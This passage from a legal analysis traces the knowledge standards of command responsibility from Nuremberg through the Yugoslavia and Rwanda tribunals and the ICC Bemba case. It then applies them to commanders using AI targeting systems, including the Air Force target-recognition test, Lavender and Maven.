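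The High Command case, against 14 senior German officers, ran from November 1947 to October 1948, according to Harvard Law School's *NMT Case 12*. The tribunal held commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if they had personally failed in some way. Poor supervision could be enough only if it amounted to "a wanton, immoral disregard" of what their men were doing. The tribunal was more willing to hold an officer responsible if he stood by while his men carried out an order from above that he knew was criminal. The judges wrote that such an officer "cannot wash his hands of international responsibility" by doing nothing (reprinted in *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals*, 1949).

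The ruling against Karl Brandt shows how much could depend on a first warning. Brandt, who held high authority over Germany's medical services, attended a conference in May 1943 at which two doctors described experiments on 75 people. These people were concentration camp inmates whom the doctors had deliberately infected, and three had died. Brandt did not object and asked no questions. The tribunal held that "the slightest investigation" would have shown him that the doctors were experimenting on prisoners without their consent. For this and other reasons, it sentenced him to death.

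Field Marshal Erhard Milch had the authority to stop other experiments, which the air force sponsored at Dachau. Another Nuremberg tribunal found no proof that he knew the subjects were unwilling or in danger, and acquitted him on that count. The commentary in Legal Tools notes that the judges did not mention any duty to find out. Both men were powerful and neither investigated, but only Brandt had heard a report of deaths.

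Other courts went further. According to Fellmeth and Crawford, the tribunal that tried Admiral Soemu Toyoda in Tokyo expected a commander to use "ordinary diligence" to learn of his subordinates' crimes. It acquitted Toyoda in 1949.

In 1971, an American court-martial applied a much narrower test. Soldiers under Captain Ernest Medina had killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968. The military judge instructed the jury of officers that Medina was responsible for his men's killings only if he actually knew that they were killing civilians, or were about to, and wrongfully failed to intervene, and that being nearby was not enough. The jury acquitted him. Yet the army's field manual also held commanders responsible if they "should have knowledge, through reports received" or by other means. Fellmeth and Crawford say that American military courts have often required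 actual knowledge, and they list several critics who consider this requirement incompatible with international law.

### From Article 86(2) to Čelebići

Article 86(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, put a rule of this kind into a treaty. A superior is responsible if he knew that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, or "had information which should have enabled" him to conclude this in the circumstances. An earlier draft used "should have known". Fellmeth and Crawford report that the drafting conference left too little published debate to explain the change. Under the final wording, a court must identify information the superior had before it can blame him for failing to draw the right conclusion.

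The statutes of the United Nations tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, set up in 1993 and 1994, used the phrase "knew or had reason to know". *Had reason to know standard*, published by the tribunals' successor body, the IRMCT, collects the main appeal rulings on the second half of this phrase.

The leading ruling is the 2001 appeal judgment in the Čelebići case. Čelebići was a prison camp in central Bosnia where guards killed, tortured and raped Bosnian Serb detainees in 1992. The defendants included the camp's commander, Zdravko Mucić. The appeals judges held that a superior has reason to know if he has some general information that puts him on notice of possible unlawful acts by his subordinates. The information can be written or oral, and it need not describe any particular crime. The judges gave the example of a commander who has heard that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable,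 or have been drinking before a mission.

The superior does not need to have read or absorbed the information. It only has to have been available to him, which the judges explained as meaning in his possession. A colonel who leaves a report about drunken soldiers unopened on his desk has reason to know what is in it, and a court can convict him even if he was unaware of the danger.

But the judges refused to punish a superior merely for neglecting a duty to acquire knowledge. Suppose a second colonel commands equally drunken soldiers but has never told anyone to report to him and has received no warning any other way. He may be a worse commander than the first, but he does not have reason to know.

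The trial judges in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, had tried to close this gap by holding that ignorance was no defence if it resulted from negligence in his duties. In 2004 the appeals judges rejected that reading and said Čelebići had settled the matter.

Deliberate ignorance is harder to use as a defence. The trial judges in the case of Stakić, a Bosnian Serb municipal leader, held that a court may presume knowledge if a superior had the means to learn of a crime and "deliberately refrained from doing so". Prosecutors can use this presumption against a colonel who orders his staff not to send him bad news. It is less useful against one who never thought about reporting, and prosecutors may find it hard to prove that a colonel's ignorance was deliberate.

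Reporting systems also affect how easily actual knowledge can be proved. Judges can infer such knowledge from circumstances such as the number of crimes, how long they went on, how similar they were and how close the commander was. Case Matrix Network reproduces several judgments in which trial judges said that knowledge is easier to prove against a commander who belongs to an organised structure with reporting and monitoring systems. A commander can therefore reduce his own legal risk by running a disorganised headquarters, which makes Amnesty International's complaint about notice-based standards more serious.

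### Notice about whom, and of what crime

Čelebići left open how closely the general information must relate to what happened. The Rwanda tribunal addressed this in the case of Ignace Bagilishema, the mayor of a commune in western Rwanda during the 1994 genocide. Any official there would have known that people were massacring Tutsi. The appeals judges upheld his acquittal in 2002, holding that knowing about the general situation was different from having information that one's own subordinates might commit crimes.

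The tribunal kept the distinction in later cases, including the 2014 appeal of Augustin Ndindiliyimana, the head of Rwanda's gendarmerie. Without it, almost every official in a country at war would have reason to know about almost every crime, and the requirement would exclude hardly anyone.

The information still did not have to come from an authority or identify anything as a crime. In the 2007 Media case, about the Rwandan radio station RTLM, a defendant argued that he could not be responsible as a superior without direct personal knowledge of the station's broadcasts. The appeals judges disagreed, and considered it irrelevant that the Ministry of Information had not described the broadcasts as criminal. They found that the defendant had reason to know of a significant risk that the station's journalists would incite serious crimes or had already done so.

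The warning must also point to the kind of crime that was committed. Milorad Krnojelac ran a prison in the Bosnian town of Foča, where guards beat and killed non-Serb detainees. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges explained that information about beatings alone does not give a superior reason to know about torture, because a beating counts as torture only if the person inflicting it has a prohibited purpose, such as extracting a confession. The superior has reason to know about torture only if he has some information, even general, that alerts him to the risk of beatings for such a purpose.

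The judges nevertheless found that Krnojelac had enough information, reversed his acquittal for the torture committed by his guards, and doubled his prison sentence to 15 years. They also held that he had enough signs of possible murders to require at least an investigation.

The same principle applies to genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group. In the 2014 Karemera case, the Rwanda tribunal's appeals judges said the prosecution must also prove that the superior knew or had reason to know of his subordinates' criminal intent, although in most cases judges will infer this from the circumstances.

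Under these rulings, a prosecutor does not need to show that the superior had information about a date, a place, a victim or a named perpetrator. But the information has to connect the superior's own subordinates with the kind of crime they committed, and Krnojelac holds that information about a less serious crime that resembles it is not enough.

### How strong the warning must be

Under the tribunal's case law, a commander's knowledge of past crimes gives him reason to know of future ones only if the past crimes were alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Enver Hadžihasanović commanded the Bosnian army's 3rd Corps in 1993, and Amir Kubura was acting commander of one of its brigades. Their trial judgment contained remarks implying that any superior who fails to punish a known crime has reason to know that it may happen again. In 2008 the appeals judges held that such a rule would be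 an error of law and that courts must assess the earlier crimes in each case.

A commander's failure to punish is still relevant to that assessment, because soldiers are likely to take it as acceptance or even encouragement. His inaction thus raises the risk he is supposed to have had notice of.

The timing of the information matters too. According to other passages from the judgment, in IRMCT's *Superior responsibility*, the duty to prevent a crime begins when the superior knows or has reason to know that someone is about to commit it, and the duty to punish arises only afterwards. Information that reaches him a week after the crime cannot show that he should have prevented it, although it may oblige him to punish it. If the crime is still going on, the information is relevant to prevention, as the judges said of what Kubura learned while his troops were looting the town of Vareš.

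These rules apply only if the people who commit the crimes are the superior's subordinates. The judges found that Hadžihasanović did not have effective control over the El Mujahedin detachment, which fought alongside his corps and included many foreign volunteers. His forces had benefited from its fighting, but this did not show that he could prevent or punish its crimes.

Strugar, also decided in 2008, came closest to defining how strong a warning must be. Pavle Strugar commanded the Yugoslav forces that shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik on 6 December 1991 while attacking Srđ, a hill overlooking it. His forces had shelled the Old Town before, and the trial judges found that before the attack began he had notice of a real risk that they would do so again. But the judges thought this was not enough, because the evidence did not show a "substantial likelihood" of it. In their view, he met the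 knowledge requirement only once the attack was under way and the risk had become clear and strong.

The appeals judges called this an error of law. It was enough that Strugar had sufficiently alarming information to put him on notice of a risk and justify further inquiry. The difference mattered because a commander can do much more about a bombardment before it starts than after.

The trial judges had also doubted that the commander would have learned anything new by investigating further before the attack. The ruling on appeal suggests that this does not excuse a commander, which is sensible because a warning can call for precautions as well as investigation. Even if he could learn nothing more, he could have explicitly ordered his gunners not to fire on the Old Town.

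No judgment in this line of cases puts a number on the risk. "Sufficiently alarming" has to cover both how likely the crime is and how bad it would be, and the judges insist on considering the superior's situation at the time. This flexibility makes it hard for a commander to know in advance which information he can safely ignore.

### Article 28 and the Bemba case

The Rome Statute, adopted in 1998, changed the test. Under Article 28, a military commander is responsible if he knew of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". A civilian superior is responsible if he knew or, as quoted by Case Matrix Network, "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" that his subordinates were committing or about to commit them. The test for commanders does not mention information. The civilian test is harder for the prosecution to meet than the one in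 Čelebići because it requires clear information and a conscious decision to ignore it.

Commentators disagree about whether "should have known" goes further than "had reason to know". Fellmeth and Crawford treat the two as nearly the same. On their view, a commander has reason to know of a crime when ordinary supervision would produce information that would alert a reasonable person, and he then also should have known of it. They cite the lawyer Guénaël Mettraux for the opposite reading of Čelebići, under which a commander escapes liability even if he takes no steps to get readily available evidence.

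Fellmeth and Crawford's reading has practical advantages, because commanders would no longer benefit from a disorganised headquarters. But it is hard to reconcile with the Yugoslavia tribunal's decisions. The Čelebići judges expressly excluded liability for neglecting to acquire knowledge, and the Blaškić judges overruled a trial judgment that had reintroduced it. The ICRC leaves the same tension in its summary, where it gives the customary "had reason to know" rule but also says that a superior who fails to keep himself informed can be responsible.

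Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) first discussed the difference at length in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who led a rebel army. In 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to support its president, and the troops murdered, raped and robbed civilians.

In June 2009 the pre-trial judges, who decide whether a case should go to trial, read "should have known" as imposing an active duty on commanders to take the necessary measures to find out what their troops are doing, whether or not any information about the crimes is available at the time. They said the drafters had intended to be stricter with military commanders than with other superiors. This reading did not affect the result, because the judges sent the case to trial on the basis that Bemba actually knew about the crimes.

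The trial judges convicted Bemba on 21 March 2016 and later sentenced him to 18 years in prison. They too found that he actually knew about the crimes, so they did not need to decide what he should have known.

On 8 June 2018 the appeals judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority held that many of the individual crimes fell outside the charges. It also held that the trial judges had made serious errors in deciding that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. In particular, they had paid too little attention to the difficulties of commanding troops in a foreign country from a distance. The majority added that a commander may weigh benefits and drawbacks when choosing between measures. It did not rule on the dispute about Bemba's knowledge.

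The treaty's wording and a pre-trial decision support the active duty to inquire, but no final ICC judgment appears to have convicted a commander because he "should have known". In its first twenty years, to 2022, the court convicted only Bemba under Article 28, and that conviction rested on actual knowledge and was reversed on appeal.

The table shows how the tests apply to four commanders whose troops are committing crimes, assuming that each could have stopped the crimes and did nothing. It uses the 2009 reading of "should have known".

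| The commander's position | Actual knowledge (Medina) | Had reason to know (Čelebići) | Should have known (Rome Statute, military) | Consciously disregarded (Rome Statute, civilian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a clear report of the crimes | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Received the report but never opened it | Not met on this fact alone | Met | Met | Doubtful, unless he chose to ignore it |
| Received nothing, because he arranged no reporting | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
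| Ran a sound reporting system that missed the crimes | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The "had reason to know" and "should have known" standards lead to different results only in the third row. Many real cases will not clearly belong in that row, because a commander whose troops commit crimes for months usually hears something about them.

### Criminal punishment for negligence

The prosecutor in Manila openly described Yamashita's case as one of criminal negligence. Under the ordinary law of negligence, a person in control of a dangerous instrument must take care to protect others, and the prosecutor saw no reason why the law of war could not apply the same principle to a general. His opponents replied that negligence might justify damages or dismissal but not a hanging. Lawyers still disagree about whether negligence can justify criminal punishment for a commander, although the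 ICC cannot impose the death penalty.

In Bagilishema, the trial judges had treated criminal negligence as a third basis of liability, alongside actual knowledge and reason to know. The appeals judges said it was unfair to convict someone on a basis that international criminal law had not clearly defined, and advised trial judges to avoid the word "negligence". They thought some breaches of duty should lead to military discipline instead of a criminal trial, but they did not say which ones.

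Critics of the "should have known" standard also object that Article 28 makes a commander responsible for the crimes themselves, even if he was only careless. Suppose a general neglects to set up a reporting system, and his soldiers commit genocide. The soldiers are guilty because they intended to destroy a group. If the general is guilty of the same crime because he was careless, the word "genocide" describes two very different kinds of fault, and the public will probably assume that he shared the soldiers' intent.

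One answer is that the commander is convicted for his own failure. The appeals judges in Krnojelac said that the prosecution charges a superior with failing in his duty to exercise control, not with his subordinates' crimes. But in Hadžihasanović, a later bench held that the gravity of the subordinates' crimes remains "an essential consideration" in deciding how serious the superior's conduct was. A commander's sentence can therefore depend heavily on how badly his subordinates behaved, even if he was no more careless than a colleague whose troops committed only minor thefts.

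Supporters of the standard can start from the point about lethal force that the United States delegation made at the Rome Statute conference. They can add that the commander has accepted the post, and that he can be taught in training that staying informed is part of it. On this view, his fault lies in an earlier decision not to set up or use the means of finding out. It matters little that he was unaware of the particular crime, because his own neglect helped keep him unaware.

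Deterrence is a second argument for the standard. The Yamashita report in Legal Tools predicts that the threat of liability will act as a "spur" to commanders who might otherwise be careless. A common objection is that nobody can be deterred from ignoring a danger he has not noticed. This is persuasive for a momentary lapse but less so for a headquarters that goes without reports for a year. A general who fears prosecution can set up a reporting system long before he hears of any particular crime.

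Fellmeth and Crawford also question the sharp line both sides draw between taking part in a crime and failing to supervise. In a shorter version of their argument, the Lieber Institute's *"Reason to Know" in the Law of Command Responsibility*, they say the distinction oversimplifies how people communicate in military organisations. A commander can signal that he tolerates abuse without giving an order, for example by never asking about it. If they are right, some of what looks like negligence is closer to encouragement. But an overworked officer may also fail to ask, and a court would need other evidence to distinguish him from one who meant his silence to signal tolerance.

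They also criticise a recent Australian inquiry into alleged killings by special forces in Afghanistan, which concluded that further investigation of the commanders was not warranted. In their view, international law misses a chance to deter war crimes when it absolves commanders who fail to train their soldiers properly.

Courts have also differed on how careless a commander must be. The High Command tribunal required wanton disregard, and the Bagilishema judges spoke of a "gross" breach. The pre-trial judges in Bemba wrote that it was enough to have "merely been negligent" in failing to acquire knowledge. A high threshold partly addresses the complaint about unfairness, because it excuses officers who make ordinary mistakes under pressure. But it also means that victims will see courts acquit some commanders who could have prevented the crimes with a little more effort.

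Article 28 also limits liability to crimes that result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. As Fellmeth and Crawford explain, a negligent commander who could not have prevented the crimes is not liable under the statute. The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals did not require this causal link.

Some national laws distinguish commanders who were careless from those who knew. Germany's 2002 code of international crimes treats a superior who knowingly lets subordinates commit a crime much like the subordinates themselves. Negligent supervision is a separate offence with a maximum of three years in prison, and it applies only if the commander could have recognised that the crime was imminent and could have prevented it. Australia replaced "should have known" with recklessness, which requires awareness of a substantial risk.

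The German approach deals with the strongest objection to punishing negligence, because a careless general is convicted only of careless supervision. It also avoids the weakness of Čelebići, under which a commander who arranged no reports could escape punishment. The Rome Statute has no such lesser offence. A judge who finds that a commander should have known about his forces' crimes must either convict him of those crimes or acquit him, and can reflect his lesser fault only in the sentence.

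## Applying command responsibility to a model instead of a soldier

Courts developed command responsibility for people who command other people. Lawyers who want to apply it to learned systems make one of two claims. Some say the doctrine applies directly, so that the system is the subordinate and its commander can go to prison for what it does. Others say only that the doctrine is a model for a duty to know, because judges have already worked out what someone in charge must find out about agents he cannot watch all the time. Only the second claim could help decide what a hospital should have known about its patient alarm, since a war crimes court will not try the hospital over it.

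### A weapon in the chain of command

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) argues in detail for applying the doctrine directly to software that attacks computer networks and chooses some of its own targets. A commander can give such a weapon orders, restrict where and for how long it operates, monitor it and withdraw it. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that this relationship "resembles and replicates" the one between commanders and soldiers.

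A weapon counts as a subordinate only if the commander has effective control over it, which means a real ability to prevent or repress its crimes. Such control can be hard to establish. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, could not communicate with its operators once it was inside the plant's network, because the network had no internet connection. For weapons like this, a court would arguably have to examine the commander's control case by case.

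One approach to applying command responsibility to a model adopts the 2009 reading of "should have known" from the Bemba case, which requires commanders to actively look for information. Under this approach, commanders cannot excuse themselves by saying that they do not understand the technology. They must learn what the weapon can and cannot do, and scrutinise its output instead of assuming it is reliable.

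Under one account of command responsibility, a commander does not have to foresee every way in which a highly adaptive weapon might react to an unfamiliar network. But a reasonable commander would not use a weapon in an environment where he cannot control it, has not tested it or cannot reliably predict what it will do. The fault therefore lies in the earlier decision to use the weapon. Even if the commander could not have foreseen that it would attack a civilian network, he could have known before deploying it that nobody had tried it on networks of that kind.

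Buchan and Tsagourias accept that nobody can test every line of code. The commander needs to understand the weapon well enough to be confident that it will comply with the law, and he is not guilty if he assessed the information reasonably but reached the wrong conclusion. They do not say how much testing would justify that confidence.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, extend the argument to decision-support systems, or "digital subordinates", which recommend targets to people who make the final decision. The commander's duty to train soldiers becomes a duty to make sure the system's design and testing are sound, and the duty to supervise them becomes one to monitor the system and override it when necessary. Since punishing software is pointless, the people behind it are disciplined instead. Scharf and Bazzy would treat developers, procurement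 officers and operators as commanders too.

Buchan and Tsagourias reject most of that extension. They would treat a programmer outside the chain of command as a commander only in exceptional cases, when he shares actual control over the weapon during the operation. Manufacturers and the officials who approve weapons would not qualify. This narrower view fits the tribunals' decisions better, because influence alone does not amount to effective control, and a developer who chose the training data two years before a strike can influence it but cannot call it off.

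### Whose crime would the commander answer for?

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that applying command responsibility directly to a weapon misunderstands the doctrine. Commanders can withdraw, replace or restrict any weapon, yet nobody treats a conventional missile as a subordinate. The other signs of control that judges look for, such as the power to promote and discipline, make sense only for people. Military training assumes that soldiers have common sense and a basic morality, which a weapon lacks. The threat of punishment can deter a soldier but not a weapon.

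Her more serious objection is that a superior answers for a subordinate's crime, and a machine does not commit crimes. She argues that the subordinate must have committed a complete crime, including its mental element, and must be punishable for it. A machine has no intent, and nobody can punish it.

Treating the human operator, rather than the machine, as the subordinate raises similar problems. An operator who fires at a school because the screen shows a command post has made a mistake, and the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. If the operator has committed no crime, his superior has no crime to answer for.

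Buchan and Tsagourias offer two replies. One is that a machine can have the necessary knowledge, because a weapon that recognises its target and is certain to destroy it is aware of the consequences. This reply is weakest when the failure results from distribution shift. If a model mistakes a school for a command post, even on this account it "knows" that it is destroying a command post, not a school.

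They prefer the reply that the harmful act is enough for command responsibility, whatever the state of mind behind it. A commander must stop a mentally impaired soldier from killing civilians, even if the impairment excuses the soldier. A commander must also intervene before a crime is complete, even if nobody yet knows who is responsible or what they intend.

These examples show that a commander should act to protect civilians, but they do not clearly show that failing to act makes him responsible for a war crime that nobody intended. If the harmful act were enough, commanders would also have to answer for a gunner's honest mistake. The tribunals also considered subordinates' states of mind. The decision in Krnojelac depended on the purpose of the beatings, and the tribunal in Karemera required notice of the subordinates' criminal intent.

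Applying the doctrine directly to a model also raises a problem of legality, the principle that people must be able to know in advance what the law punishes. Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly and forbids them to extend it by analogy. Article 28 makes commanders responsible for crimes committed by "forces", which a commentary cited by Spadaro interprets as organised armed forces, groups and units. Buchan and Tsagourias themselves call the relationship between commander and weapon "analogous" to the one between commander and soldier, and Scharf and Bazzy ask judges to adapt the doctrine.

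A defender of direct application could answer that Article 22 governs the definitions of crimes, while Article 28 only determines who is responsible for them. But that distinction would matter little to a commander facing a long prison sentence. The Bagilishema judges had a similar concern when they refused to convict on a basis the law had not clearly defined. If states want commanders to answer for machines as they do for soldiers, they can amend the treaty for future cases.

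However, Spadaro thinks the doctrine is useful for defining what superiors must do to prevent war crimes when their forces use autonomous weapons. Someone can therefore agree with all her objections and still use the tribunals' tests to judge whether a commander knew enough about a model.

### Can a commander know enough?

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer, proposes that commanders must be able to understand an autonomous weapon's capabilities and limits, restrict at least when and where it operates, and investigate if it does something unexpected. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that mistakes other things for tanks slightly more often than a human would. A commander could keep it on roads far from towns, use it when there is little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. These restrictions also reduce distribution shift, because they keep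 the weapon in conditions closer to those it was tested in.

Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, doubt that commanders can meet the "should have known" standard for autonomous systems. With soldiers, a commander stays informed and watches for signs of coming violations, but Jenks and Roff argue that this becomes impossible when AI systems carry out many tasks within a mission. They would ask instead whether the commander behaved reasonably, as judged by other commanders with enough training to have an opinion. If a violation was foreseeable, they would hold the officials who reviewed and approved the weapon criminally liable instead of the commander.

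"Impossible" seems too strong. The "should have known" standard already covers only what a reasonable commander would have found out, so their alternative is closer to it than they suggest. But they have a good point about training. An experienced officer knows what to ask about a platoon that has been drinking, but armies have much less experience deciding what to ask about a model's training data.

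Jenks adds in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022) that someone sets a weapon's risk tolerance before the weapon reaches the commander, who may disagree with that choice or not know about it. He also describes a commander who knows that an AI system has mistaken a school for a command post and sends it out again. Miller thinks the first such accident may be unforeseeable, but that a commander who keeps using the weapon without investigating can hardly call the next one unforeseeable.

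Distribution shift can make it unclear what counts as the first accident. If a weapon misidentifies trucks in snow in January and in dust in July, the January failure may have been a warning that the commander ignored, or the two failures may have been separate accidents.

Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) starts from the possibility that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposes that states should be responsible for serious violations of this kind, much as tort law makes people pay for harm that is not criminal. Victims would then not have to prove what any particular officer knew in order to claim against the state.

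Miller replies that an unforeseeable first accident is not a loophole unique to AI, since a satellite-guided bomb can also go astray. This is a good defence of the commander, but it does not address the victims' need for compensation. Kevin Jon Heller makes a related argument that the gap in accountability matters only if it is larger than the one with human soldiers. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objects that people should not accept the existing gap as inevitable. She also points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, which makes the comparison difficult.

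Scharf and Bazzy reject strict criminal liability for individuals because serious international crimes have traditionally required a guilty mind. They propose accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on systems that make unlawful attacks more likely. They cite the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, who had knowingly helped a group that attacked a Congolese village. Their proposal seems more likely to increase the incentive to remain ignorant of how a system works than to remove it, as they expect. A rule that punishes only knowing contributions gives people less reason to investigate than one based on what they should have known.

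### Which facts would give notice of distribution shift?

Leaving aside whether a machine can commit a crime, we can use the tribunals' tests to ask when a commander has had enough warning that a model may fail. Knowing only that models often fail on unfamiliar data is similar to knowing that massacres were happening across Rwanda, which in Bagilishema did not amount to notice about the mayor's own subordinates. The warning about unfamiliar data applies to nearly all learned systems, so if it were enough, every commander who used one would have reason to know of every failure.

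The position changes when the commander also knows something about his own system. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), gives the example of an algorithm trained in cities that flags certain behaviour as hostile. In the countryside, the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian life. A commander who knows where the system was trained and where he is sending it has information specific to the system and the mission. He is much like the commander in the Čelebići example who hears that his soldiers have been drinking. Both know of a particular reason why something might go wrong, without knowing that it will.

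Knowing that models often fail in new conditions still matters under "should have known", because a reasonable commander who knew this would ask what conditions the model was trained in. If he never asks, he may escape blame under Čelebići, because nobody gave him the information, but not under the 2009 reading of Article 28.

Krnojelac is harder to apply. Suppose a system has mistaken tractors for tanks in a desert, and the army now wants to use it in a forest. The tribunals did not require information about a particular place, so the desert error could still give the commander notice despite the change of terrain. But they did require the information to point to the right kind of crime, and for a model the nearest equivalent is the kind of error. A report that the system misses half the tanks in a forest shows a danger to the commander's own troops, but it would not give him notice that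 the system will attack farmers.

The cause of an error matters more for models than for soldiers. A guard who beats prisoners in one camp may well do so in the next, but a model's mistakes can depend on dust, the angle of the sun or the type of camera. If testers trace the desert error to dust, it is a strong warning about other dusty places but a weak one about a damp forest. If nobody finds the cause, the commander should worry more, because he knows that the system confuses tractors with tanks but cannot tell where it is safe to use.

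Buchan and Tsagourias take a broader view of notice. They say a commander should have known of a danger if the weapon had mistaken a civilian network for a military one in training, if technical reports had shown that its software was defective, or if the press or security companies had reported erratic behaviour. They cite Krnojelac to argue that courts must look at the information as a whole and that it need not be specific. But the judgment also required notice of the kind of crime at issue, so a press report that a weapon often crashes should not count as a warning that it attacks civilians.

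Under Strugar, the information need only be alarming enough to justify further inquiry. So if the possible harm was grave, a change of sensor, poor results in similar terrain or a series of targets that operators had to reject could each be enough, even without proof that the model would probably fail in the mountains.

The arithmetic from the district hospital's alarm also applies here. Imagine a system that detects 90% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. On a test range with 100 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, 91% of its alerts are correct, but on a busy road with 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, only about 8% are. A commander who has these rates and knows how much civilian traffic uses the road has enough information to recognize the danger, even if nobody has done the calculation for him.

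If there is no time to test the system in the mountains, the commander can still keep it away from villages, require a second source for each target or use something else.

### The Air Force test

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a news report from December 2021, gives a real example of such a failure. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking obliquely for one surface-to-surface missile, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, but was 90% confident in its answers.

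The 90% was the program's own confidence. Defense One reports that the program performed well under perfect conditions, but does not say that anyone had measured its accuracy at 90% or that Air Force staff believed it was that accurate. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but the original report concerns a test.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, so the result does not show which change caused the failure. The report also omits the number of cases and the kinds of error. The kinds of error matter because a program that misses missiles endangers civilians in a very different way from one that reports missiles where there are none. Simpson blamed the training data, and gaps in such data are hard to fill because armies may have plenty of images from above but very few from other angles, and cannot easily photograph an enemy's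 missiles.

The program's confidence scores are the most troubling part, because they were its measure of its own reliability and were wrong just when the commander would have needed them. They implied that about 10 in 100 identifications would be wrong, but at 25% accuracy, about 75 would be. A method that estimates accuracy from confidence, like the one Garg and colleagues developed, works only if the relationship between confidence and error stays the same.

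The table applies the tribunals' tests to four imaginary commanders. Each wants to use such a program with the new sensor, and each commander's forces then attack civilians because of the program's errors. The table again leaves aside whether anyone has committed a crime.

| What the commander has | Had reason to know (Čelebići) | Should have known (2009 reading) |
|---|---|---|
| A report showing that the program often mistakes civilian vehicles for missiles with the new sensor | Yes | Yes |
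| A note that all the training images came from another sensor and angle | Probably | Yes |
| Only the program's confidence scores | No | Yes, if he could reasonably have asked about training or testing |
| Good results from a realistic test with the new sensor, but an unforeseeable failure in use | No | No |

The problem remains even when humans review a model's output. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on a later Air Force test in which AI planning aids made subtle errors, such as failing to consider which sensor suited the weather. Reviewers can correct an error like that only if they know enough about sensors to notice it.

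### Lavender

The Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender, an Israeli system, scored people in Gaza on how closely they resembled members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Scharf and Bazzy's summary of the reports, the system flagged as many as 37,000 men as potential militants, and the military began to use it widely once its accuracy reached 90%. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

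The Israeli military disputed this account. In an April 2024 statement to the Guardian, it denied using an AI system to identify militants and described its information systems as tools for analysts. Scharf and Bazzy give the 10% error rate as a fact, but it comes from press reports, and the military has not published data that would let anyone check it.

Even if the figure is accurate, its meaning is unclear. If 10% of the 37,000 were errors, that would be 3,700 people. But one officer told the Guardian that the numbers changed all the time, depending on "where you set the bar" for a Hamas operative. Someone with a distant connection to Hamas could count as a correct identification under one definition and an error under another. Even a correct identification would not settle whether attacking the person was lawful.

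The figure may not have stayed accurate either. Bo points out that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances. The system reportedly used changing phone numbers as one sign of membership. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* (2024), which accompanied a report for the ICRC, notes that civilians in Gaza often change their numbers because they have lost their phones or their service in the war. If a model learned this sign in calmer times, its link to membership would weaken during the war. This would be a concept shift, and the people in charge could have foreseen it without knowing anything about the software.

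If commanders did know of a 10% error rate, they had more than notice of a possible failure. They would have known that the list contained many mistakes but not which names were wrong, so they had good reason to check each one. A 20-second check that mainly confirmed the target's sex would not have been enough. No court has made findings on these facts, and Bo wrote in May 2025 that there had been no war crimes prosecutions over AI-enabled targeting.

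### Duties that apply without the doctrine

Commanders have other legal duties that do not depend on whether a model can be a subordinate. Before an attack, they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take care to avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and choose the weapon that endangers civilians least when several would achieve the same advantage. Miller infers that commanders need to know how often an autonomous weapon mistakes civilian objects for military ones. A false alarm rate measured on terrain unlike that where the weapon will be used would not meet that need.

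Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. To do this, they need evidence of the weapon's accuracy and reliability in its intended use. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. Scharf and Bazzy argue that systems like Lavender should go through such a review.

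A review before use can also go out of date. Jenks describes a weapon that adds new targets to its library while it circles over the battlefield. It could learn the wrong lesson from an enemy's deception after the review is finished.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires tests to show that autonomous weapons work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Miller quotes the 2012 version, and the department kept the requirement when it reissued the directive in 2023. A test that used only one sensor at one angle would hardly satisfy the requirement if soldiers were going to use other sensors or angles.

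The directive does not cover decision-support systems, however, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* (2026). They recommend extending the directive to these systems, legally reviewing the systems as a means or method of warfare, and making a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI helps choose targets. Congress has separately provided for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, but the framework was unfinished when the paper was written.

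The United States already relies heavily on systems such as Maven, a platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff select targets. According to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Bloomberg and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in adverse conditions. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. A commander who has seen these figures has notice that Maven performs poorly in bad weather and other adverse conditions, which is much more specific than knowing that models can fail.

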